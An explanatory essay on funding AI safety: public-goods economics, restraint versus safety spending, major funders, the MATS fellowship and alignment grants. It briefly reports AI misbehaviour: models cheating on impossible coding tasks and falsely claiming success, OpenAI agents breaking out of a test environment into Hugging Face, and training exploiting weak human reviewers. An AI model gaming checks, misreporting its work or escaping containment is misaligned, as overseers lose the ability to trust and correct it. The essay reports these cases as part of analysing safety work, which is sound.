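# AI safety that one state or funder can buy without giving up capability

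## Paying for safety versus giving up advantage

AI safety is the field of research, engineering and policy aimed at keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns everyday failures such as false answers or unfair decisions. A smaller part concerns catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes mass death or permanent loss of human control, through misuse or through the AI's own actions. Governments, charities and AI companies can all act on that risk. Some of their options, such as research grants, cost money, while others involve giving up an advantage. A developer that postpones a powerful new model loses customers, and its home country may lose a military lead.

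### Three routes to catastrophe

An engineered pandemic would begin with a person or group using an AI system's scientific help to make a pathogen or make an existing one more dangerous. In a cyberattack on vital systems, attackers would use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in the software behind electricity, water, hospitals or payments faster than defenders could repair them. Loss of control could happen without an attacker, if an AI system pursued aims that its developers and users never intended and they could no longer correct it or shut it down. These risks can combine, since a system outside human control could itself attack a power grid.

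Early signs of these problems were visible by 2023, when *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues) pointed out that AI systems could already reinvent dangerous chemicals and solve basic problems in synthetic biology, and that AI-written malware might threaten critical infrastructure. It also noted that getting a system to act as intended in unfamiliar circumstances was hard and might get harder.

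Each route has several steps, and blocking any one of them lowers the risk. Someone who wants to start a pandemic needs instructions, but also DNA, laboratory skill and a population without a vaccine. A government can therefore pay for pandemic defences without changing any AI model. Loss of control has fewer steps that can be blocked from outside the AI systems, so funding to prevent it goes mostly into understanding and correcting the systems themselves.

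### Sorting measures by what they cost

Capability is what an AI system can do, and therefore the commercial or military advantage it gives its owner. Safety spending is money spent to lower catastrophic AI risk without requiring the payer to slow, limit or withhold its own AI. Restraint is giving up speed, capability or deployment to lower that risk. The amount spent doesn't affect the distinction, so a billion-dollar vaccine programme is still safety spending, and a decision to wait six months is restraint even if it costs nothing.

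Most measures can be classified by whether they slow the payer's own AI, remove abilities from it, or give rivals something useful. A measure that does none of these is purely safety spending. One that slows the payer's AI or removes abilities from it is, to that extent, restraint.

Help to rivals is harder to judge, because only help that makes them more competitive counts against the funder. A rival that adopts a better method for catching deceptive models becomes safer, which also benefits the funder. But if the method also makes the rival's product more capable, which researchers call a capability spillover, the funder loses some of its advantage.

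Whether paying for safety means giving up advantage depends on who pays. A charity owns no advanced AI, so funding safety work cannot slow its own models. A state that hosts frontier developers (the companies or public bodies building the most capable models) has reason to treat their competitive position as its own.

The table applies the questions to a dozen measures. In the table, "alignment research" means trying to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and "interpretability research" means trying to work out from a model's internal activity how it produces its behaviour.

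| Measure | Slows the payer's AI? | Removes abilities? | Helps rivals compete? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants for alignment and interpretability research | No | No | Sometimes, through capability spillover | Spending |
| Training new safety researchers | No | No | A little, if they later join a rival | Spending |
| A public institute that tests models | Only if release must wait for the result | No | No | Spending |
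| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | No | No | No | Spending |
| Vaccines, outbreak detection, software repair | No | No | No | Spending |
| Recording and investigating AI incidents | No | No | A little, by exposing a developer's faults | Spending |
| Securing model weights against theft | A little, through access controls on staff | No | No, it denies them a copy | Borderline, mostly spending |
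| Reserving computing power for safety work | Yes, if it comes out of existing stock | No | Indirectly, if the payer's progress slows | Borderline |
| Sharing test results with other developers | No | No | Depends on the detail | Borderline |
| Deleting dangerous knowledge from a model | A little | Yes | Yes, if customers wanted that knowledge | Restraint |
| Holding back a finished model | Yes | Yes, from customers | Yes, they take the customers | Restraint |
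| Pausing training | Yes | No | Yes, they gain time | Restraint |

Anyone who copies a model's weights, its trained parameters, has the model. Protecting the weights slows the developer's staff somewhat but preserves the developer's lead, so even a purely selfish company has reason to pay for some protection. Whether using computing power for safety gives up capability depends on where the chips come from. A developer that sets aside 20,000 of its 100,000 chips for safety experiments loses a fifth of the computing power it could have used to build better models. But a government that rents 20,000 additional chips for university researchers gives up only the rent, unless chips are so scarce that its own developers can't get enough.

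Whether sharing test results gives up an advantage depends on how detailed they are. Competitors can learn little of commercial value from a report that a particular model gives usable help with nerve agents. They may learn a good deal from a full account of the prompts, tools and training used to draw out that ability, and criminals may learn even more.

### Public goods and free riders

Most of the spending in the table pays for what economists call public goods. The economist Scott Barrett, in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), gives the two standard conditions for a public good: one person's use of it leaves no less for others, and nobody can exclude anyone from it. A lower chance of a pandemic meets both conditions, and so does a published research finding.

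Public goods are hard to fund because people can enjoy them without paying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes a free rider as "someone who receives a benefit without contributing towards the cost of its production". Within a country, the state solves this problem with taxes, but nobody can tax the countries themselves.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes incentives for both AI developers and governments to free-ride on others' safety investments. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that developers do too little safety research of their own because the costs come up front and much of the benefit spills over to other firms. A state or a foundation can fill some of that gap because it does not need to sell the result.

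The size of the shortfall depends on how separate contributions combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked this out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), which introduced those terms. Here x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of n actors, and X is the amount of the good that everybody then enjoys.

- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Cuts in greenhouse gases work this way, since a tonne is a tonne wherever it comes from.
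- Single best effort, or "best shot": X = max(x₁, …, xₙ). One successful mission to deflect an asteroid protects everyone.
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ). A disease that survives in one country is not eradicated.

Barrett, in *Why cooperate?* (2007), gives each of the three a chapter, arranged by how many states have to take part.

Hirshleifer found that voluntary underprovision is milder for weakest-link goods than for goods that depend on the ordinary sum of contributions, and worse for single-best-effort goods. In the weakest-link case, nobody can make up for a shirker, so anyone who shirks reduces the good for himself as well. Where one best effort is enough, a second payer's money is wasted, so every possible payer has a reason to wait for somebody else. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the prediction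 on people who contributed in turn, and free riding followed the predicted order.

Hirshleifer's comparison is compatible with the common view that a good one country can supply alone is the easy case, because the two claims concern different obstacles. His comparison is about willingness to contribute, while in practice weakest-link goods often fail because a country is unable to contribute. A collapsed state, for example, cannot run a vaccination campaign whatever its incentives. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, when the country still had a government that could help isolate patients and vaccinate contacts. That government fell in 1991, and *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a commentary in Resources, expresses doubt that the world could repeat the achievement under later conditions.

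### When one payer gains enough to pay alone

Mancur Olson's general analysis of the free rider problem, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), includes an exception. Suppose a public good costs C and is worth V to the whole group, and one member receives a fraction F of that value. If F × V is greater than C, that member gains from providing the good even if it pays the entire cost.

In an invented example, a research programme costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in a thousand. The catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion, so the programme is worth $100 billion to the world. A large state that would bear a quarter of the damage gains $25 billion from the programme, far more than the $1 billion it would spend. A small state that would bear half a percent gains only $500 million, so it will not pay for the programme alone. A state has reason to fund the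 whole programme by itself if its share of the damage is larger than C/V, the programme's cost divided by its value to the world, which here is one percent.

Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods applies the same rule to polio vaccines, where the United States gained enough to justify the full cost. The end of smallpox vaccination was worth about $150 million a year to the United States, while all the international assistance to the eradication campaign came to $98 million over roughly ten years. The United States could have paid for all of that assistance and recovered the money in about eight months.

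It did not, and the campaign came close to failing. Barrett calls the voluntary contributions "miserly". The likely reason, given in Anomaly's (2009) review of Barrett's book, is that leaders would rather leave the cost to another country that can afford it. Olson's condition therefore creates a presumption that somebody will pay, which is weaker than a prediction.

Even a willing payer stops spending too early. The large state in the example spends until its last dollar brings it one dollar of benefit, though that dollar brings the world four dollars' worth.

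A further difficulty with AI is that the one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, and much disagreement about safety budgets comes from different estimates of this number. A finance minister who thinks the programme lowers the risk by only one in a hundred thousand values it at $250 million and refuses to fund it, without making any error in arithmetic.

When no single state can contribute enough, several can pool their money, as European states did for the particle physics laboratory CERN. Ho and colleagues sketched an AI Safety Project along the same lines. They expected the main obstacles to be getting access to advanced models and drawing safety researchers away from the leading companies. Money alone would not quickly secure that access or increase the supply of safety researchers.

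### Why the same payer may refuse restraint

Now offer the large state a different bargain. It and a rival of equal size both host frontier developers, and each considers a one-year delay. Either delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a thousand, which is worth $25 billion to each state, as before. But a state that delays alone also loses $60 billion in sales and strategic position to the other. The large state's results, in billions of dollars, are these:

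| | Rival delays | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Large state delays | +50 | −35 |
| Large state continues | +85 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, the large state is $35 billion better off continuing. The same reasoning applies to the rival, so both continue and end at zero, although each could have had $50 billion if neither had continued. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The research programme avoids it because it costs $1 billion whatever the rival does, and the state that pays for it loses nothing if the rival also benefits.

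Barrett separates the two problems in *Why cooperate?*, giving "mutual restraint" its own chapter. His earlier chapter for the task force shows how a unilateral sacrifice can cancel its own benefit. When a country cuts pollution, its industry's costs rise, production moves abroad, and emissions there go up. Slower AI development in one country could likewise send customers and investors elsewhere. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly concludes that without cooperation, states rationally sacrifice verification of their AI systems to preserve relative capability.

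Restraint can still be rational in some cases. In the example, delaying alone is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 2.4 in a thousand, so a government that believes stopping its own developers' next model would lower the risk by more than that should stop them, whatever anyone else does.

Agreements can also change states' incentives. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, combined trade restrictions on non-members with payments to poorer members, and it worked. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes a comparable arrangement, in which a coalition of democracies would open its markets only to AI services that meet verifiable safety standards.

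Anomaly notes that the chemicals banned under the Montreal Protocol had cheap and effective substitutes, whereas fossil fuels did not, and this helps explain why the Kyoto climate treaty went so much worse. Similarly, if research can cut the safety tax (the performance, time or money a developer loses by applying a safety method), then money spent on it now makes later restraint less of a sacrifice.

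### Which kind of good each measure resembles

Polio shows that a problem can need only one funder at the research stage but every country at a later one, in this case eradication. The March of Dimes, a private American charity, funded the research behind both polio vaccines, which countries around the world now use.

Alignment research has the same two parts, discovery and adoption. Discovery is close to a single best effort, because once one team has shown how to stop a model from deceiving its users and published the method, a second discovery adds little. Adoption is close to a weakest link, because one careless developer with a sufficiently capable model can endanger everybody. The weakest-link description is only approximate, since a careless developer with a weak model poses little danger. It is more accurate for open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can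 run them or remove their safeguards.

Interpretability tools also resemble a single best effort, though the work of applying them to each model is cumulative. Training researchers is cumulative too, since each new person contributes a little more. Government testing has two parts, as alignment research does. One good institute can devise a test for everyone, but any dangerous model that goes untested leaves a gap in protection.

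DNA screening is the clearest weakest-link case on the list, because a buyer turned away by one supplier can try the next. Barrett also puts defence against bioterrorism in this class. If a country captures only a fraction of the benefit of prevention and cannot rely on others to prevent an attack, Barrett expects it to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting damage at home, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

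Those stockpiles are hardly public goods, since a dose given to one person can't be given to another. Designing a vaccine depends on the single best effort, and so does writing a fix for a flaw in software used worldwide. Installing the fix is closer to a sum, because each hospital that does it becomes safer and a little less useful to attackers as a way into its neighbours' systems. Incident records are also a sum, because each report makes them more informative, although a single thorough investigation can provide a lesson that every developer can use.

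## Funders and the supply of trained researchers

By Olson's reasoning, a large state should be the main payer for safety because it has the most to lose. But so far a few private donors have supplied most of the money that reaches researchers outside the AI companies. The largest is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mostly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its commitments to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field were $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. The speed of this growth seems to have surprised even Coefficient Giving, whose *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned in March that its AI giving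 might not rise dramatically that year.

### Who pays, and how much

Coefficient Giving's figures in the table are its own. Most of the others are rough estimates based on what each funder has announced.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | over 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation, "AI resilience" grants | 0 | over 130 |
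| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |

These add up to about half a billion dollars in 2025 and $1.7 billion in 2026, with some double counting because funders also give to one another. Many of the largest grants cover several years, so researchers will not spend the full $1.7 billion in 2026. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control, is getting more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, a forecasting and data group, is getting $68 million over three.

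Some of the money also has little to do with catastrophe. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, was finalising its $130 million when Zaremba, the head of the programme, set out four areas for it in *Resilience in the age of AI*: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks on vital systems, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The last is a worthy subject but has little to do with catastrophe. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the foundation's chair, Taylor (2026), promised at least $1 billion within a year across all programmes, which include Alzheimer's research and community grants. The total is much smaller under a strict definition of AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) put it at $220 million in 2025, less than Coefficient Giving alone reports for its broader portfolio.

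Public money is harder to add up because governments spread it over testing institutes, research councils and defence agencies. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded testing institutes, costs tens of millions of pounds a year. A reasonable guess is that all governments together spend a few hundred million dollars a year.

All of this is small beside the cost of building AI. In February 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors to expect capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, most of it on servers and data centres. At that rate, Alphabet spends as much as the year's philanthropic total in less than four days. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the same machines run Google's search and cloud businesses, and developers also pay their own safety researchers. But developers' joint giving is modest. The Frontier Model Forum's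 *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the industry body's shared research fund at a little over $10 million.

Much safety research examines models that somebody else has already paid to train, and a good idea for catching a deceptive model may cost a few salaries and some rented chips, so safety doesn't necessarily need a hundred times more money. Funders themselves mostly think that money isn't the scarce resource.

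### What slows the spending

Coefficient Giving says the main limit on its work is staff time. Its staff have to find each project, judge the people behind it and negotiate a budget. A recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year and plausibly more than $100 million. Recruiters have reason to make a job sound important, but these estimates are consistent with a small staff handling very large sums.

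One remedy is to require fewer approvals for each grant. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million for an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety, and the approval came twelve days after the first conversation. Requiring fewer approvals surely speeds up grantmaking, but it also gives fewer people a chance to notice a bad grant, and in a field with one dominant funder there may be nobody else who reviews it.

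Founders are scarce as well. In December 2025 lukeprog (2025), a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, complained in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that funders received no promising applications for most of the work they wanted done, such as policy advice in neglected countries. By the following autumn Coefficient Giving said there were more promising projects than people to work on them. Both complaints describe the same shortage of people able to start and run organisations to do the many things worth doing.

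Organisations also need time to grow. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to some students' side project, a summer programme that became MATS. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and is now the largest research fellowship in AI safety. *Regranting in 2026* traces a similar path from a $143,000 start-up grant in August 2023 to the research group Timaeus. Timaeus has since merged with Resolution, a new alignment organisation that Coefficient Giving is backing with $160 million. Manifund, which arranged the start-up grant, chose that example while raising money, so it can't show how often such grants succeed, but it does show that Coefficient Giving could put a large sum to use in 2026 partly because somebody had spent a small one three years earlier. Coefficient Giving has found that helping to create a new organisation initially takes far more staff time per dollar than enlarging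 an old one, but can produce better results later.

Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, estimates that the whole field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. The $1.7 billion for 2026 is therefore roughly $400,000 to $850,000 per worker, including those whose salaries AI companies already pay. Not all of that money can go to wages. Coefficient Giving now encourages the groups it funds to ask for more computing power as well as higher salaries, and computing power is the one input a rich funder can buy almost immediately.

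### Money from AI fortunes

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion of new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away a tenth of that each year, they would give roughly $40 billion a year, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Berger compared this to four or five Gates Foundations. The money would go to all sorts of causes, and only part of it would reach AI safety.

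Chuzeville estimated the size of that part with a model of when shareholders can sell, how fast they give and what they care about. In the base case, giving to AI safety jumps from $410 million in 2027 to $6.8 billion in 2028, but the field can use only $920 million of it well that year and needs until 2033 to catch up. Chuzeville presents this as a scenario, not a forecast. The 2028 jump comes from assumptions about when two groups of owners will sell their shares, and the near-term numbers already look low, given that Coefficient Giving's broader portfolio passes $1 billion in 2026. The gap between available and usable money seems a sounder result than any of the dollar amounts, because it assumes only that fortunes can grow faster than organisations.

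TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises a different worry, that the next wave of funding for groups like Redwood Research would come from shares in the companies they examine. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate, spending six days on OpenAI's premises with two researchers from the evaluation group METR. Redwood could lend him because Coefficient Giving had awarded it $36 million the previous November, from a Facebook fortune.

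Such money would rise and fall with AI share prices. TNW argues that a crash would cut the budget for scrutiny just as the need for it grew. That is right if prices fall because of an accident, or if companies short of cash start skipping tests. But if prices fall because AI progress has stalled, the risk falls too and the lost money matters less.

Conflicts of interest are harder to dismiss. A donor who still owns shares in a company loses money when a grantee's report damages it, and the grantee can work this out without being told. Donors can remove most of the problem by selling their shares before making grants. The OpenAI Foundation can't easily do this, since its wealth consists mainly of OpenAI shares and its board overlaps heavily with the company's. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, to its board, which may improve its judgement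 but doesn't change its assets. Some in the industry call Coefficient Giving "the Anthropic Foundation", but Berger denies that it is.

Multi-year grants partly protect recipients from both problems. Tax revenue is less exposed to either, which is one reason for a state to pay for independent scrutiny even when philanthropists could afford it.

### What a training programme does

If researchers are in short supply, the obvious thing to buy is training. MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher for twelve weeks, in Berkeley, in London or remotely. *Applying to MATS* describes the routine. In the early weeks, the fellow and mentor choose a project, and the fellow writes a research plan, the first of two formal milestones. After that, the fellow mostly does research, meeting regularly with the mentor and with a research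 manager who helps get stuck projects moving. The program holds short talks every week, and fellows share an office, meals and housing. It ends with a poster presentation, the second milestone, and about three-quarters of fellows then continue for another six to twelve months with full funding.

MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, of whom 600 reached the last stage and 120 received offers, a little over 5 percent (MATS, 2026). The same analysis gives some reason to doubt that the process picks the right 120. Across three earlier cohorts, everything in the applications together explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in how mentors later rated the fellows. A timed coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. Weak correlations are partly to be expected, because the people admitted were already similar to one another. Still, it seems likely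 that a good number of rejected applicants would have done about as well, and that MATS could grow without much loss of quality if it had the mentors. Good mentors would be hard to add, however. MATS alumni report that the least useful mentors were the ones with little time or little experience, and a funder cannot produce additional senior researchers in twelve weeks.

Each additional fellow costs MATS $40,800, according to Kidd. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. The cost is rising. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS offers technical fellows up to $16,000 of computing a month.

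The average cost per fellow is higher than the cost of adding one more. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash gifts in 2025, when the program took roughly 200 fellows. That is around $100,000 per fellow, though part of the money pays for the extension and for later cohorts. About $20 million of the gifts came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

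Other routes into the field are cheaper or slower. BlueDot Impact, founded in 2022, runs short online courses in which small groups discuss set readings, and many people use them to find out whether the field suits them. AI companies run their own fellowships and also use them to recruit. Universities offer the deepest training, but a doctorate takes four to six years, and many of these funders think transformative AI may arrive sooner. MATS takes people at every stage. In its 2024 alumni survey, 40 percent of respondents had only a bachelor's degree and 20 percent had a doctorate.

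### The claim that 80 percent stay

Coefficient Giving reports that over 80 percent of MATS alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. The figure is MATS's own count, and Coefficient Giving is MATS's main funder. Berger also discloses in a footnote that his wife works at MATS. None of this makes the figure wrong.

The wording has also changed. *Apply to MATS 9.0* states that 80 percent of those who finished before 2025 are working on AI safety or security. The MATS website now gives 80 percent for all alumni. Coefficient Giving's version adds "over" and "full-time."

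*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* gives an earlier, more detailed count. MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, and 72 people, or 46 percent, replied. Of these, 49 percent were working or interning on alignment or on methods for controlling AI, and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78 percent. "Independently" can mean a productive researcher with a grant or somebody between jobs. One respondent had been applying for safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful to live on.

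The people who didn't reply matter more. If all of them had left the field, the true share would be 36 percent (0.46 × 0.78). If all of them had stayed, it would be 90 percent. The true share is probably nearer the top of that range, but the survey can't establish this. A later survey, by MATS in 2025, has the same problem. It got 123 responses from alumni, and MATS warns in its analysis that successful and enthusiastic alumni were more likely to answer.

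*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* gives more exact figures for the most committed fellows, those who stayed on for the extension. About five months after the programme, 61 percent of them were working full-time on AI safety and another 22 percent were doing some safety-related work. The total is 83 percent, so "over 80 percent" is accurate only if part-time and loosely related work counts. This was one small cohort, and some of its members may have found jobs later.

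The one outside check is Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which reviewed the public profiles of 647 fellows and alumni of nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS. About 80 percent worked in AI safety. Using profiles avoids survey non-response, but it misses anyone who left the field and never listed the fellowship. Clay had no formal definition of safety work, judged many cases by eye, and asks readers to treat the result as a rough indication. The headline figure is therefore believable for alumni who can be traced, if "safety" is defined generously.

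The number who went to frontier developers is less clear. MATS says that more than 200 alumni work at a group of employers that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but also Britain's AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND and several non-profits. Clay estimated that 4.5 percent of fellows, around 30 people, worked at frontier developers outside the safety teams. The line between safety and capabilities work can be blurred. In the 2024 survey, three alumni said they worked on AI capabilities. Two were helping to train Anthropic's basic models, one of them alongside alignment work, and the third was supporting start-ups meant to improve safety. A funder who wants to avoid speeding up AI can tolerate a few percent of fellows moving into capabilities work, unless they are unusually good researchers.

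### Who would have come anyway

Even a perfect count of where alumni work would not show how many researchers the programme added, because some might have entered the field anyway. Suppose a place costs c, a share r of fellows end up in the field, and a share b would have ended up there without the programme. Each researcher the programme adds then costs c / (r − b). If c is $40,800 and r is 0.8, that comes to $102,000 when b is 0.4 and $408,000 when b is 0.7. Nobody knows b, but it could easily be high for a programme that admits one in twenty applicants, many of whom are already set on this career. In the 2024 survey, 30 percent of alumni said they would have come without a stipend, so at least some needed little persuading.

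Kidd thinks this is the wrong test. Training a safety researcher takes a long time and many drop out, so MATS aims less to convert people than to speed up those already inclined, who would otherwise move to a research hub and email mentors who might not reply. If a fellow would have reached the same job a year later anyway, MATS has bought a year of a researcher's work for about $40,000, which is less than a year's salary. But the evidence that MATS speeds people up is mostly what alumni say about themselves. When asked in 2025 how MATS had helped, 32 alumni credited better research skills, 30 a stronger CV and 24 the people they had met. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV may only put one applicant ahead of another for the same job.

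The broader evidence has a similar weakness. Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, and over 60 percent named a specific training or outreach project as one of the most important influences on their choice of path, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. But the survey covered only people who had stayed in the field, and people are not good at knowing what they would have done without such a project.

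A randomised trial would do better, and Kidd has set out the case for one. MATS had 600 finalists for 120 places in summer 2026. It could award some of the places by lottery among applicants near the cut-off, then compare those who won a place with those who didn't after about a year. If selection is as noisy as MATS's own analysis suggests, the lottery would lower the quality of the intake only slightly. The trial would still measure careers and papers, not risk. Kidd points out that nobody can directly observe a reduction in the chance of catastrophe, and that proxy measures may mislead.

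### Pay and departures

Researchers may not stay where the funder who trained them would like. Berger writes that some of the people Coefficient Giving tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies. Coefficient Giving won't match that pay, but it is considering raising its own and expects to help other organisations do the same. The problem is worse for government institutes, and Berger told Smith that those in America and Britain have had trouble keeping staff.

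The number of experienced people is roughly fixed over a year or two, so higher pay in that period mostly moves them between employers. Three of Coefficient Giving's senior AI strategists, Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, left in 2025, Carlsmith for Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation hired another colleague, Jacob Trefethen, to run its medical grants. Coefficient Giving is now trying to draw staff away from frontier developers, among others, with Project Tailwind, a scheme for would-be founders. One of its employees argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that many recent recruits at research groups, including Anthropic's safety teams, would do more good by leaving to train others.

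Some movement of researchers between developers, non-profits and governments is useful. A researcher who has worked inside a developer knows what outside testers should look for, and Berger expects non-profits to train people whom regulators can hire later. But a funder who counts every new hire as an addition to the supply of researchers will overestimate what its money has achieved. For example, Coefficient Giving made its largest ever AI safety grant to Resolution, whose leader, Geoffrey Irving, had already been working on the same problem for the British government as chief scientist of its AI Security Institute.

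## Alignment research

Irving worked in government, and now works at Resolution, on how to train an AI system when people can no longer check its work. Developers train today's models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a second model to predict which answer they will prefer, and the main model then learns to produce answers that score well. This method works as long as the people comparing answers can tell a good one from a bad one.

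### When approval stops being evidence

Suppose a model writes research reports, and reviewers catch nine in ten of its arithmetic errors but only one in ten of its badly designed experiments. Training penalises only the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the model's arithmetic improves quickly while its experimental design barely improves. Most of the remaining errors are then ones that reviewers miss, so a high approval score is weaker evidence that a report is sound than it was when training began.

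Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect this to matter most on tasks with no clear standard of success, where human judgement is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph has no precise standard either, but people do it reliably. Deciding whether an experiment on a small model reveals anything about a much more capable one is far harder. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving compared the problem to the board game Go. A program that trains only against a weak opponent, which is the human judge's role in human feedback, learns tricks that beat that opponent and then loses badly to a strong one.

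Models already exploit weak checks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests from spring 2026 in which developers gave their own models impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 percent of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent. The testers could catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible, but nobody knows in advance whether an open research problem can be solved.

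Many people at AI companies are less worried, because they expect good behaviour to carry over from tasks that people can judge to tasks that they can't. Irving recalls having this argument in about 2018 with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Irving distrusts this expectation partly because of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022 that avoided racism when answering factual questions. When its developers also taught it poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. More capable models probably generalise better than Sparrow did, and Irving accepts that training on good behaviour in one area can improve behaviour in others. But all the evidence on either side comes from models whose work people can still mostly judge.

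Alignment research looks for reliable ways to make AI systems behave well. One approach, scalable oversight, is to find a training signal that stays accurate on work too hard for a person to assess unaided. Another is to understand training well enough to predict when good behaviour will carry over to new situations.

### Sixty small bets

Britain's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project, a fund of just over £15 million, in July 2025. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals, which outside experts reviewed, and announced the first 60 grants in February 2026.

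The fund had more promising applications than it could pay for, whereas funders in this field usually complain of too few good projects. Irving wrote on Bluesky that about 100 applications were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. New partners then added £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, bringing the total to £27 million. The other backers include Canadian and Australian government bodies, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000. Researchers can also get computing power, for which Amazon offered up to £5 million in credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

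LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems, including to what these systems should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. They will also check whether it improves performance, so success could also make AI more capable.

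Some grants are modest, such as the $165,000 (presumably Canadian dollars) that two researchers at the Canadian institute Amii (2026) each received for a year's work. Linglong Kong is studying whether statistical corrections during training can stop a model from drifting into cheating. Bei Jiang is adapting other fields' methods for rare events to estimate how often a language model will fail in ways that ordinary tests miss.

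Spreading money this widely makes sense when one success would benefit everybody and nobody can tell where it will come from. If each of the 60 projects had an independent 2 percent chance of an important result (an invented figure), the chance of at least one would be about 70 percent (1 − 0.98⁶⁰). But projects that share a mistaken assumption would fail together, which is a reason to fund economists and physicists as well as computer scientists.

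The institute promised a second round for summer 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund's website, now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The change may be partly because several members of the team that ran the fund have left for Resolution.

### One large bet

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving has promised $108 million of it, including a small budget for Resolution to make grants to others. The remaining $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. This gives Coefficient Giving some protection if Resolution can't find enough good people, which is a real possibility in this field. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the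 first conversation.

Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, divided among research directors who work fairly independently. It plans to develop mathematical theory, relying heavily on AI systems as research assistants. The founders think theory suits AI assistance because a proof is easier to check than a judgement about what an experiment means, so AI-generated mathematics should contain fewer undetected mistakes. They also plan to test their theories in small experiments as a second way to discard bad ideas.

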